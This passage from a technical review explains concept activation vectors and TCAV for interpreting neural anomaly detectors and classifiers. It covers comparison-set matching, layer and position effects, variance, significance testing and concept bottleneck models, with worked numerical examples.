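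*Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data* (Brenner, Knispel and colleagues, 2024) applied concepts of all three kinds to a network that classifies EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal. Three concepts were types of epileptic discharge, which should count towards "abnormal". The others were eye movements and background activity, which also occur in healthy people, and recording artefacts. The discharges had significant TCAV scores in all four layers tested. The other concepts had no significant influence in the earlier layers but had a few high scores in the last ones.

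Those few high scores could indicate a shortcut. But the linear classifiers were least accurate for these concepts, and an excerpt labelled "eye movement" could contain part of another event. The result would have been easier to interpret with cleaner concept sets.

### Matching the comparison examples

The NSAID concept shows how a poor comparison set can put a confounder into the CAV. Every positive example ends in a kidney injury, so if the comparison patients were ordinary admissions, the linear classifier could separate the groups by the injury alone. The network predicts the risk of kidney injury, so a step along that CAV would raise its output even if the network did not use NSAIDs in its prediction.

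Suppose one activation records the drug and another records the injury. The network's output has the gradient (0, 2), so it depends only on the injury. The NSAID patients average (1, 1) and ordinary patients average (0, 0.1). The CAV is the difference scaled to length 1, about (0.74, 0.67), and the output's derivative along it is 1.3. If the comparison patients also have kidney injuries, they average (0, 1). The CAV becomes (1, 0) and the derivative is 0, which is correct because the output doesn't depend on the drug.

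Mincu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing comparison patients who had a kidney injury but had not received an NSAID. They also matched the groups on age, gender, length of stay, time from admission to injury, and death in hospital, using an algorithm that minimises the total difference between the groups.

A factory makes the same mistake if it photographs rejected parts at an inspection bench and intact ones on the production line, because the CAV for "cracked" may then point towards the bench's lighting. Experts can also match the examples too closely. If a scratch makes metal shinier, choosing only equally shiny intact parts removes some of the scratch's effect from the comparison.

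### Layers, overlapping concepts and position

A CAV can mislead even when the expert has labelled every picture correctly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues examined three reasons for this in *Explaining Explainability*. They used a classifier for everyday photographs and networks trained on Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures of simple shapes. They control each shape's colour, texture and position in Elements, so they know which concepts an accurate network needs.

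CAVs for the same concept in two layers generally don't have the same effect on the network. Nicolson and colleagues prove that they can have the same effect only if the part of the network between the layers is linear, apart from a periodic component whose period is exactly the step along the CAV. In one test on Elements, "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the linear classifiers were over 93% accurate at both. In the photograph classifier, "striped" influenced "tiger" in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

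To measure how common such conflicts are, they calculated a score that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they split evenly. The score averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on photographs. But 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on photographs were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. They recommend testing several layers.

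**Overlapping concepts.** They also trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

In the second version, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably didn't rely on redness. The high score came from the overlap with "triangle". Mutually exclusive concepts can overlap too, because a CAV for "red" partly means "not blue" and "not green". The recommended check is to compare the CAVs with each other to see whether related and opposite concepts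 relate as an expert would expect.

A CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. Many image networks arrange their activations in a grid that corresponds to positions in the image. Nicolson and colleagues divided each CAV into one piece per grid position and measured the length of each piece. When the stripes in the concept set were always on the left, the longer pieces were on the left too. For the class "striped triangles on the left", stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while stripes on the right often had no significant influence. The researchers recommend plotting the lengths to reveal this dependence on position. If every example crack is on the rim of a bottle, a CAV may similarly describe only cracks on the rim.

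The researchers then applied these checks to a melanoma classifier, using 70 images for each concept. Experts had labelled the clinical signs, and the researchers labelled three possible artefacts themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. The linear classifiers for the clinical signs were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and 60–75% accurate when the comparison images were ones that experts had labelled as lacking the sign.

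But with the new comparison images, CAVs for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison set caused this. Both CAVs probably represent, in part, the presence of vessels, since the comparison images show none. To isolate irregularity, an expert would have to compare irregular vessels with regular ones.

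They concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. But the scores had looked convincing because they mostly agreed across layers and the irregular signs counted towards melanoma. A result that matches the expert's expectation is therefore weak evidence unless the CAVs have passed separate checks.

### Measuring a concept instead of naming it

A 1 mm crack and a 30 mm crack both count as "cracked", but an engineer may want a detector to treat them differently. Many medical concepts, such as the texture or shape of a structure, also need a continuous scale, as *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) points out. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replace the linear classifier with a linear regression. If $c_j$ is the crack length in picture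 $x_j$, the analyst looks for the vector *w* and constant *b* that give the smallest squared errors in

$$c_j \approx w \cdot f_l(x_j) + b$$

The regression concept vector points along *w*, the direction in which the predicted crack length rises fastest. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a CAV.

In the regression, a step of length 1 along the vector raises the predicted crack length by $\lVert w \rVert$ millimetres, so dividing the directional derivative by $\lVert w \rVert$ gives the change in anomaly score per predicted millimetre. If *w* is (3, 4) and the gradient is (2, 1), then $\lVert w \rVert$ is 5, the directional derivative is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2, and the score rises by 2/5 = 0.4 per predicted millimetre. This is accurate only for small changes, and only if a longer crack moves the activations in this direction.

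Graziani and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. They measured the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei in 300 tissue patches in which experts had outlined the nuclei. They combined the directional derivatives into a single score:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\text{mean of the derivatives}}{\text{standard deviation of the derivatives}}$$

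Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression explains. They then divided all the scores by the largest absolute value. Contrast within the nuclei had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so it counted towards "tumour". Correlation, a texture measure, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so it counted against "tumour". For one shape measure, the regression was so unstable that its direction may have been random. This measure passed the significance test on the TCAV scores, but its Br was almost zero.

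Br is less suitable for an autoencoder's bottleneck, where the average derivative can be close to zero for every concept. The choice of examples also affects the regression. If 90 of 100 parts have no crack, the regression mainly separates cracked parts from intact ones. Fitting it only to parts with cracks of different lengths isolates the effect of length.

### Concepts in signals and time series

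People can recognise stripes at a glance, but few can recognise a fault in a plot of raw vibration data. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, built their concept examples from the physics of the fault. A bearing holds a rotating shaft on a ring of balls. Whenever a ball hits a damaged spot, the machine briefly rings like a bell. The rate of these impacts shows whether the damage is on the outer or the inner ring:

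$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right), \qquad f_{\text{inner}} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left(1 + \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

In these formulas, *n* is the number of balls, $f_r$ the rotation rate, *d* the ball diameter, *D* the bearing diameter and α the contact angle. With nine balls, 30 rotations per second, *d/D* = 0.2 and α = 0, damage on the outer ring causes 108 impacts per second and damage on the inner ring causes 162.

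The positive examples were simulated signals that had the right impact rate and varied in loudness, pitch, decay and noise. The comparison signals varied in the same ways but had random impact rates, so the rate was the only systematic difference. A comparison set can hardly be better matched than this. Decker and colleagues simulated 200 signals of each kind and repeated every test with ten pairs of sets.

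All five network designs classified faults accurately on one of the two data sources, but only two separated the concepts clearly. A network can evidently classify faults accurately without encoding the expert's concept in a form that a linear classifier finds. One of the two networks that separated the concepts had a TCAV score of about 0.8 for outer-ring faults and a much lower score for inner-ring faults. It recognised 89% of outer-ring faults but only 60% of inner-ring faults, so the concept test pointed to a real weakness.

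Like most applied studies of expert concepts, this one tested supervised classifiers trained on labelled faults. The simulated signals could also help test an unsupervised detector. An engineer could add the ringing to a recording of a healthy bearing and compare the anomaly scores before and after.

For time series, experts must also decide when the concept is present. Mincu and colleagues compared three ways of fitting a CAV to a time window, using the activation at the end, the activations at every step, or the difference between the activations at the end and the start. All three found the concept in artificial data, though using the difference was less accurate. The window shouldn't be too long, because it can then contain several kinds of event. Brenner and colleagues cut each excerpt to the duration of the labelled event and criticised an earlier study for using 60-second windows.

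### When the concept is itself an anomaly

Defects are rare, so an expert may have only a dozen cracked parts. Twenty photographs of the same crack count as one example, and they should all go either into the concept set or into the data for checking it. If they are split between the two, the linear classifier can succeed by recognising that part.

Experts can't collect examples of a fault that nobody has seen yet, but broad concepts such as "missing material", "foreign object" or "wrong position" are more likely to cover it than named defects are. Broad concepts can also hide differences, as with the detectors that found red ink more easily than black ink, so it is worth dividing each one into subgroups and testing these separately.

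Defects also lie outside a normal-only detector's training data, which conflicts with the usual advice on concept sets. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs for 32 concepts in the same scene classifier, once with labelled images from the ADE20k collection and once with labelled images from Pascal. Both sets of CAVs separated their concepts reasonably well, but the cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept averaged less than 0.1, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation from refitting. Another possible cause is that things appear at different rates in the two collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

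Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images whose distribution resembles that of the training data. An expert can follow this advice for lighting and healthy variants, but not for cracks if the detector was trained only on intact parts. The next best choice is cracked and intact examples of the same product, photographed with the same camera. Even then, the code may not represent cracks, so the analyst should check the CAV on cracked parts that were not used to fit it.

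### Synthetic examples

An expert can produce hundreds of matched pairs by painting cracks onto photographs of intact parts. But the CAV may pick up traces of the editing, so the comparison images need a similar edit, such as a harmless machining line painted with the same tool. Decker and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating both sets, so the CAV couldn't separate them by whether they were simulated. The simulated signals may still produce activations unlike those from any real machine.

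To check their synthetic examples, Brenner and colleagues represented the frequency bands that doctors use to describe EEGs in two ways, by filtering real recordings and by generating artificial waves. With both methods, only the two slowest bands, delta and theta, had significant TCAV scores when the comparison examples were random recordings. When they compared the bands with each other instead, theta remained significant but delta didn't. Results can therefore agree across both methods and still depend on the choice of comparison examples.

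The most direct check is to fit the CAV to painted cracks and then test whether it separates real cracked parts from intact ones. This requires only a few real defects.

### Agreement between experts, sites and devices

The applied studies give little information on whether a second expert would have chosen the same examples. Brenner and colleagues mention that imperfect agreement between doctors may limit the accuracy of EEG classifiers to about 90%. A single epilepsy specialist labelled the events in their own hospital's recordings.

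Simple agreement can look better than it is when a concept is rare. Suppose two inspectors each call 10 of 100 parts scratched and agree on 90 parts overall. They then agree on only 5 of the 15 parts that at least one of them called scratched. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is 82 parts here:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The inspectors should label independently and without seeing the detector's scores, since an alarm could influence what they see. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If the inspectors disagree often, the definition should be revised. The analyst can also repeat the test without the disputed examples.

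Site and device matter in a similar way. If all the cracked parts come from one factory and all the intact ones from another, the CAV may represent the factory instead of the cracks. Each site should therefore contribute both positive and comparison examples. The analyst can also leave one site out of the concept set to check whether the CAV works there. The same applies to operating conditions. In *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023), all the neural networks for detecting bearing faults became less accurate at a rotation speed absent from their training data.

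Brenner and colleagues repeated their EEG test with labelled events from a second hospital, which had one of the three types of epileptic discharge. That type was again significant across the layers, and the control concepts scored low overall.

Schwinghammer and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for 48 networks, using three collections of skin images taken with different equipment, and averaged the scores over groups of concepts. The averages typically changed by 0.03 or less from one collection to another, though the largest change was 0.238. Their conclusion that TCAV needs no extra effort to cope with such differences goes too far, because they changed only the images in the reference group and took the concept examples from the same database every time. When Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the concept examples instead, the resulting CAVs were almost unrelated.

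### How many examples and concepts are enough?

Published studies use from 30 to several hundred examples per concept, depending on how many the researchers had rather than how many a test requires.

| Study | Concepts | Examples per concept | How well a linear model found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining Explainability* | Rulers, dark corners, dark borders | 70 | 80–90% accuracy |
| *Explaining Explainability* | Clinical signs, compared with random images | 70 | 50–65% accuracy |
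| Brenner and colleagues | Patient's sex or age group | 75 | Low accuracy |
| Schwinghammer and colleagues | Clinical signs | 96–392 | Average F1 score of 0.705 (random baseline: about 0.5) |
| Decker and colleagues | Impact rate of a bearing fault | 200, simulated | Clear separation in two of five network designs |

The same 70 images were enough for a ruler, but they were either far too few or the wrong ones for a clinical sign. The choice of network and the difficulty of the concept matter as much as the number of examples. Experts can add examples until accuracy on unseen parts stops improving. If accuracy levels off near chance, the CAV is unusable at that layer, but experts can still test the concept by editing the input.

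Ramaswamy and colleagues also advise using only concepts that are easy to learn. One explanation in their study described the class "bathroom" through concepts such as "toilet" and "shower", all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network is therefore unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising those concepts.

People can only handle a limited number of concepts. In an experiment with 125 online participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people identified 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32. Even with 8 concepts, they predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% when they saw example images instead, and results varied widely between participants. These were lay people looking at everyday scenes, so an inspector who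 knows the product may handle more concepts.

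## How stable is a concept direction, and when is its score significant?

An analyst who refits the CAV for "scratched" with the same scratched parts but new comparison parts gets a slightly different direction. The TCAV score can change too, although the detector is the same. More examples reduce some of this error, but not the part that comes from how TCAV counts derivatives and how the linear classifier chooses its direction.

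### Sampling error in the direction

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* holds the concept examples fixed, because they are scarce, and increases the number *N* of random comparison examples, which are usually easy to get. It measures instability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries across refits. For several ways of computing a CAV, this sum falls roughly as 1/*N*, so using ten times as many comparison examples reduces the variance to about a tenth.

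The proof concerns very large *N*. With 10 to 300 comparison examples, how much the variance falls depends heavily on the fitting method. For one layer of an image classifier, the paper summarises the measured variance with curves of the form *a/N* + *b*. When the CAV is a difference of means, the curve is 7.24/*N* + 0.01, so going from 10 to 300 examples removes about 95% of the variance. For the original TCAV software's default linear classifier, the curve is 3.01/*N* + 0.49, and the same increase removes only about 37%. That classifier's training is itself random, which may explain why so much variance remains.

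The concept examples contribute sampling error as well. For a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of the CAV, from which the total variance is

$$\frac{V_{\text{concept}}}{n_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{V_{\text{comparison}}}{n_{\text{comparison}}}$$

where each *V* is the total variance of the activations within a group and each *n* is the number of examples. Suppose both variances are 1. With 12 cracked and 12 intact parts, the total is 0.167. With 1,200 intact parts, it is 0.084, and no number of intact parts can bring it below 1/12. For rare defects, the cracked parts soon account for nearly all the sampling error.

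### Why the TCAV score may not settle

In a reference group of 100 inputs, the derivative might be clearly positive for 50 and clearly negative for 30. For the other 20, it would be exactly zero along the CAV that unlimited comparison examples would produce. A CAV fitted to a limited number of examples differs slightly from that one, so these 20 inputs get tiny positive or negative derivatives. If their gradients are similar, the derivatives change sign together, and the TCAV score can be 0.7 after one refit and 0.5 after the next. Adding comparison examples shrinks these derivatives but doesn't stabilize the score, because TCAV counts only their signs.

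*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* calls such inputs borderline points. If an input's derivative is small but not zero, the derivative's sign eventually settles. The effect of borderline points differs greatly between models. With the default classifier, the fitted curves imply that the standard deviation of the TCAV score levels off at about 0.06 in the image classifier. In a small network that predicts income, it levels off at about 0.27 for the concept "female", which is enough to turn a neutral score into a strong one.

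Averaging the scores of *s* independent refits divides the variance by *s*. For a fixed number of comparison examples, the paper therefore recommends many smaller refits for a stable score and one large fit for a stable direction.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice on scores, because splitting the examples makes each CAV noisier. For example, if an input has a true derivative of 0.2 and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√*n* with *n* examples, one fit with 100 examples gets the sign right 98% of the time. Each of ten fits with 10 examples gets it right only 74% of the time, so this input adds about 0.74 to the averaged count when it should add 1. The averaged score is steadier but closer to 0.5 than it should be.

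### Replacing the yes-or-no count

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which replaces each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. For *m* inputs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S(x_i)$ is the directional derivative, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation it would have across refits. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant κ sets how steeply the votes rise.

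With κ = 1 and $\tau_i$ = 0.2, derivatives of 1, 0.2 and 0.02 count as 1.00, 0.84 and 0.54. Under the original rule, all three count as 1. If the gradient is exactly zero, the input counts as 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about the derivative. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over *s* refits but needs only one CAV. Its variance is never larger than the average's, and is about a third lower for a single input with a true derivative of zero. As κ approaches infinity, the formula becomes ordinary TCAV.

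The standard deviation $\tau_i$ doesn't require refitting either. If the CAV is a difference of means and *g* is the gradient at the input, the analyst can compute $g \cdot a$ for the activation *a* of every example. The analyst then divides the variance of these numbers within each group by the group's size and adds the two results to get $\tau_i^2$.

The experiments used bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the examples in each setting. Ordinary TCAV was the most variable method. The version with κ = 1/√(*s* − 1) closely matched the average over five refits and had the lowest variance. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it is of little use to an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most.

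The researchers had no true concept direction to compare with, so they used two reference directions computed from many more examples. One pooled all the birds, and the other weighted each species equally, because some attributes are more common in some species. The version with κ = 1 did particularly well when compared with the pooled reference, but the smoother version was more robust when compared with the balanced one. α-TCAV accounts for random error in the CAV, but it can't correct a concept set in which the attribute is correlated with species.

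The score also does not depend on the size of the effect. If every gradient were a million times smaller, $S(x_i)$ and $\tau_i$ would shrink by the same factor, leaving the score unchanged. A negligible derivative therefore gets full weight if its sign is certain. Schnoor and colleagues also define a simpler version, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, with one constant $\alpha$ for all inputs. This version gives small derivatives less weight, but the analyst has to choose $\alpha$ to suit the scale of the detector's score.

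### Encoding and decoding directions

A linear classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two groups, which may differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. Suppose a layer has two activations. Scratches and bright lighting both raise the first, but only bright lighting raises the second. A scratch adds (1, 0) to the activations on average. Within both the scratched and unscratched groups, each activation has a variance of 1, and lighting gives the two activations a correlation of 0.8.

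The best way to recognise a scratch is to take the first activation and subtract part of the second, which removes much of the variation due to lighting. If *d* is the difference between the group means and Σ is the covariance within the groups, the best separating direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

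Scaled to length 1, the decoding direction is (0.78, −0.62). It is useful for reading the concept from the activations. The encoding direction, (1, 0), describes how the concept, here a scratch, changes the activations. The two directions are 39 degrees apart.

TCAV needs the encoding direction, because its derivative is meant to show how the score changes when the concept increases. If the anomaly score has the gradient (1, 2), the derivative is 1 along the encoding direction and about −0.47 along the decoding direction. The classifier's CAV is the decoding direction, so scratches would appear to lower the anomaly score although they actually raise it. More examples don't fix this, because the classifier has already found the best separating direction.

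Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose pattern-based CAVs to correct this. An ordinary classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. They reverse the regression and predict each activation from the label *t*, which gives

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

For yes-or-no labels, this points in the same direction as the difference of means. In the example, the average lighting is the same in both groups, so it cancels out and the result is (1, 0).

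To compare the two kinds of CAV, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated images of birds whose class depended on a single body part. They could then measure the difference between each image's activations with and without the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network design, pattern-based CAVs were closer to these differences on all three datasets, while the classifier's CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The first measure favours the difference of means, because the "true" direction is itself a difference in activations, but this is also the direction that TCAV is meant to use.

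For the generated birds, the networks had to use the body part that defined each class, so a TCAV score near 0.5 would be wrong. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in three network designs. Classifier-based CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5 in two of the designs and did equally well in the third. But the measure ignored whether a score was above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 would have counted as a success even though the part should have supported its class.

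In a separate, more convincing test, Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks to stop relying on the timestamp, using the CAV to specify what to suppress. In one network, the timestamp area's share of heatmap relevance fell from 62% to 54–60% with four kinds of classifier-based CAV, and to 26% with the pattern-based one. In two other network designs, the choice of CAV made little difference.

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. An analyst who sets a large penalty may therefore be using something close to a pattern-based CAV without knowing it, so a report on a concept test should name the fitting method and its penalty setting.

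The difference of means only removes variation that is unrelated to the concept label, so the comparison examples still have to be well matched.

### Concepts that don't form a single direction

Some concepts have no single direction. Suppose a network places zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). No straight line separates the striped animals from the others, and both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. An industrial concept such as "wrong gloss" can cause the same problem if it includes both parts that are too shiny and parts that are too dull.

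Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, replace the direction with a region. They measure closeness with a kernel, a function that is large for nearby activations and small for distant ones, for example $k(a, b) = \exp(-\lVert a-b \rVert^2/2)$. The concept density at an activation *a* is its average closeness to the *n* concept examples minus its average closeness to the *n* comparison examples:

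$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(a, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(a, a_i^{-})$$

At the zebra's position, the average closeness is 0.51 to the striped animals and 0.14 to the others, so the density is 0.37. At the lion's position it is −0.37. The concept region could be every point with a positive density. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar use the kernel to train a support vector classifier, which requires only some of the examples to classify a new input.

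The method was tested on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 200 concept examples and 200 comparison examples per concept. On unseen examples, the kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in late layers. Low accuracy for a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't encode a concept.

The TCAR score is the share of class members whose activations lie in the concept's region. Across class-concept pairs, its correlation with the true share of examples showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV is meant to measure whether the network uses a concept, regardless of how common the concept is.

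For an anomaly detector, TCAR would show what share of the flagged parts the network represents as scratched, but not whether scratches raised their scores. An analyst can run a directional test by replacing the fixed CAV with the gradient of ρ at each input, which points towards increasing concept density. But both ρ and its gradient are close to zero for inputs far from every example, so this test is least reliable for the most unusual inputs. If an expert can divide the concept into "too shiny" and "too dull", fitting two ordinary CAVs is simpler.

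### A sound significance test

The result of the usual t-test on the refitted TCAV scores depends on the number of refits. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the t statistic is 1.3 after 10 refits and 8.9 after 500. An analyst can therefore make a trivial difference significant by running more refits.

Reusing the same concept examples in every refit causes a more serious problem, because a meaningless concept can then test as significant. Suppose all inputs have the same gradient *g*, and $g \cdot a$ has a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary pictures. An analyst picks 30 pictures at random and calls them a concept. Their average $g \cdot a$ will typically differ from the true mean by about 0.18, while the average for 300 comparison pictures will differ by only about 0.06. If the concept average is 0.18 too high, the derivative is positive in about 99.9% of refits.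 The TCAV score is then 1 almost every time, and the random pictures pass the t-test as a significant concept.

A sound test has to vary the concept examples too. It can proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the concepts, layers, reference group and effect size that would matter.
2. Check the concept classifier on parts it has not seen. An accuracy of 65% on 20 parts is 13 correct answers, and guessing does at least that well 13% of the time. On 40 parts, the same accuracy has a probability of 4% under guessing. These figures assume equal numbers of parts with and without the concept.
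3. Refit the CAV many times, drawing new samples with replacement from the concept examples, the comparison examples and the reference group. Photographs of the same part should stay together. The spread of the results gives an interval for the effect.
4. Build random-concept controls by shuffling the labels of the concept and comparison examples and repeating the whole calculation. If the examples come in matched pairs, swap labels only within pairs.
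5. Correct for the number of concepts and layers tested.
6. Report the size of the effect beside the p-value.

For step 4, with *K* shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an effect at least as large}}{K + 1}$$

Reaching a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. A small p-value means the concept examples differ from the comparison examples in a way that affects the score, but a confounder could be responsible. For anomaly detectors, a useful additional control is a set of parts with a rare but harmless feature. If "scratched" and "unusual label colour" have similar effects, the detector may be reacting to rarity in general.

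The correction in step 5 can require many shuffles. Testing 20 concepts at 5 layers takes 100 tests, and about 5 would pass at the 0.05 level even if no concept had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 and requires at least 1,999 shuffles per test. Choosing one layer in advance reduces the number of tests to 20. Reporting that a concept was significant "in at least one layer" is misleading without a correction.

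To estimate the effect size, the analyst can multiply the gradient by the difference between the group means, without scaling that difference to length 1. The result estimates how much the anomaly score would change if an intact part became scratched. Suppose the estimate is 0.01 and a typical intact part scores 2 below the alarm threshold. The effect may be highly significant, but it covers only 0.5% of that distance.

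Schnoor and colleagues show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that someone can also manipulate a TCAV score to get a particular result, so an independent analyst should be able to repeat the test.

### When the gradients are close to zero

Detectors trained only on normal data make several of these steps harder. If an autoencoder's bottleneck gradient is zero, every refit gives a TCAV score of 0. The t statistic then divides by zero, and some software reports the result as highly significant. α-TCAV correctly gives 0.5 if the gradients are exactly zero, but rounding errors can produce tiny gradients that it treats like any others.

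The analyst should therefore recompute some of the derivatives with higher numerical precision. If their signs change, the original values were rounding noise, and the analyst shouldn't count them as positive or negative.

When a concept's measured effect is close to zero, label shuffling still protects against false discoveries, because the shuffled concepts' effects are close to zero too. But the test then has almost no chance of detecting a concept that matters, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the detector is insensitive to scratches. As a positive control, the analyst can add deep scratches to a few intact parts and confirm that their anomaly scores rise. If the concept test still finds no significant effect, it is unsuitable for the layer being tested.

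Step 2 is also harder, because the bottleneck may not encode scratches that the detector finds reliably. If the concept classifier fails there, the analyst can repeat the test on the residuals or on frozen features.

Deep SVDD has a milder version of the problem. Training draws normal inputs towards the centre, where the derivatives are small, so errors in the CAV can easily flip their signs. For both kinds of detector, the change in score after a realistic edit measures effect size better than the derivative does. One can adapt the shuffling test by also making a harmless control edit to each part and randomly swapping the labels "scratch" and "control" within each pair of edits.

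## Is it better to build the concepts into the detector?

A concept test can fail because the finished detector does not represent the concept. To avoid this, a developer can design the detector to estimate named concepts first and then compute the anomaly score from those estimates. Such a network is called a concept bottleneck model. Its bottleneck is a layer with one output per named concept, whereas the numbers in an autoencoder's code have no meaning assigned in advance.

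### Reading a score from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept predictor *g* turns the input into a list of concept values $\hat{c}$, and a score predictor turns that list into the anomaly score. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is zero in the invented example below:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j\, \hat{c}_j(x)$$

| Concept | Weight | Value, flagged part | Contribution | Value, typical normal part | Contribution |
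|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Stained | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Label present | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | 2.1 | | −0.5 |

The flagged part scores 2.6 higher than the normal one, and "scratched" accounts for 2.4 of that. The label contributes −1.0 to both scores, so it explains none of the difference, although it would rank second in a list of the largest contributions. If an inspector sees that the scratch is a hair on the lens, she can set "scratched" to 0, and the score falls to −0.6.

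Training such a model usually requires labeling every training image for each concept and for whether it shows an anomaly. Normal-only training has no anomalies to label, so each of the following designs changes the training method.

### Concept labels on normal images only

Rafiee Sevyeri, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Anomaly Detection via Concept-based Explanations*, add concepts to an existing detector called GOAD. GOAD applies 72 fixed transformations to every normal image and trains a network so that images transformed in the same way form a cluster. A new image gets a high anomaly score if its transformed copies don't fall into the right clusters. The new version, ACE, also learns to predict concept labels on the normal images, and training minimises

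$$L = \alpha L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{clusters}}$$

where α sets how much the concepts count.

Rafiee Sevyeri and colleagues treated one class at a time as normal and the other classes as anomalies. Adding concepts raised the average AUROC from 0.667 to 0.676 on bird species and from 0.511 to 0.544 on tissue slides from 13 types of cancer, and left it at about 0.525 on faces. With a stronger base detector, the average hardly changed on birds and faces and rose from 0.624 to 0.648 on tissue. Adding the concepts therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but explanations of a detector with an AUROC of 0.544 are of little use because it performs only slightly better than chance.

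Concept accuracy was 84–94% on birds and 83–93% on tissue. These figures are hard to judge without a baseline, because a model that always answers "absent" is 90% accurate for a concept that appears in 10% of images.

### A concept branch trained on defects

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) trains a full concept bottleneck on photographs of industrial products. Its detector, CONVAD, has two branches. One predicts fewer than 50 concepts per product, such as "hole" or "visible ink" for hazelnuts, and computes the probability of an anomaly from them. The other is a network trained only on normal images to reproduce the concept branch's features. It reproduces them poorly on defective parts, and the mismatch at each position gives a heatmap and a second anomaly score.

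These products had no concept labels, so Stropeni and colleagues used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to write the concept lists and label the images. Its labels matched human labels 91.3% of the time on a sample of 400 images, but they were less reliable for the concepts that indicate defects. On hazelnuts, about 3 in 10 of its "yes" labels for these concepts were wrong, and it missed about 3 in 10 true cases.

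They trained CONVAD with three amounts of information about defects. The table gives the AUROC on MVTec AD.

| Defects used in training | Concept branch | Visual branch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Synthetic, plus one real example per defect type | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| All real defects in the training data | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

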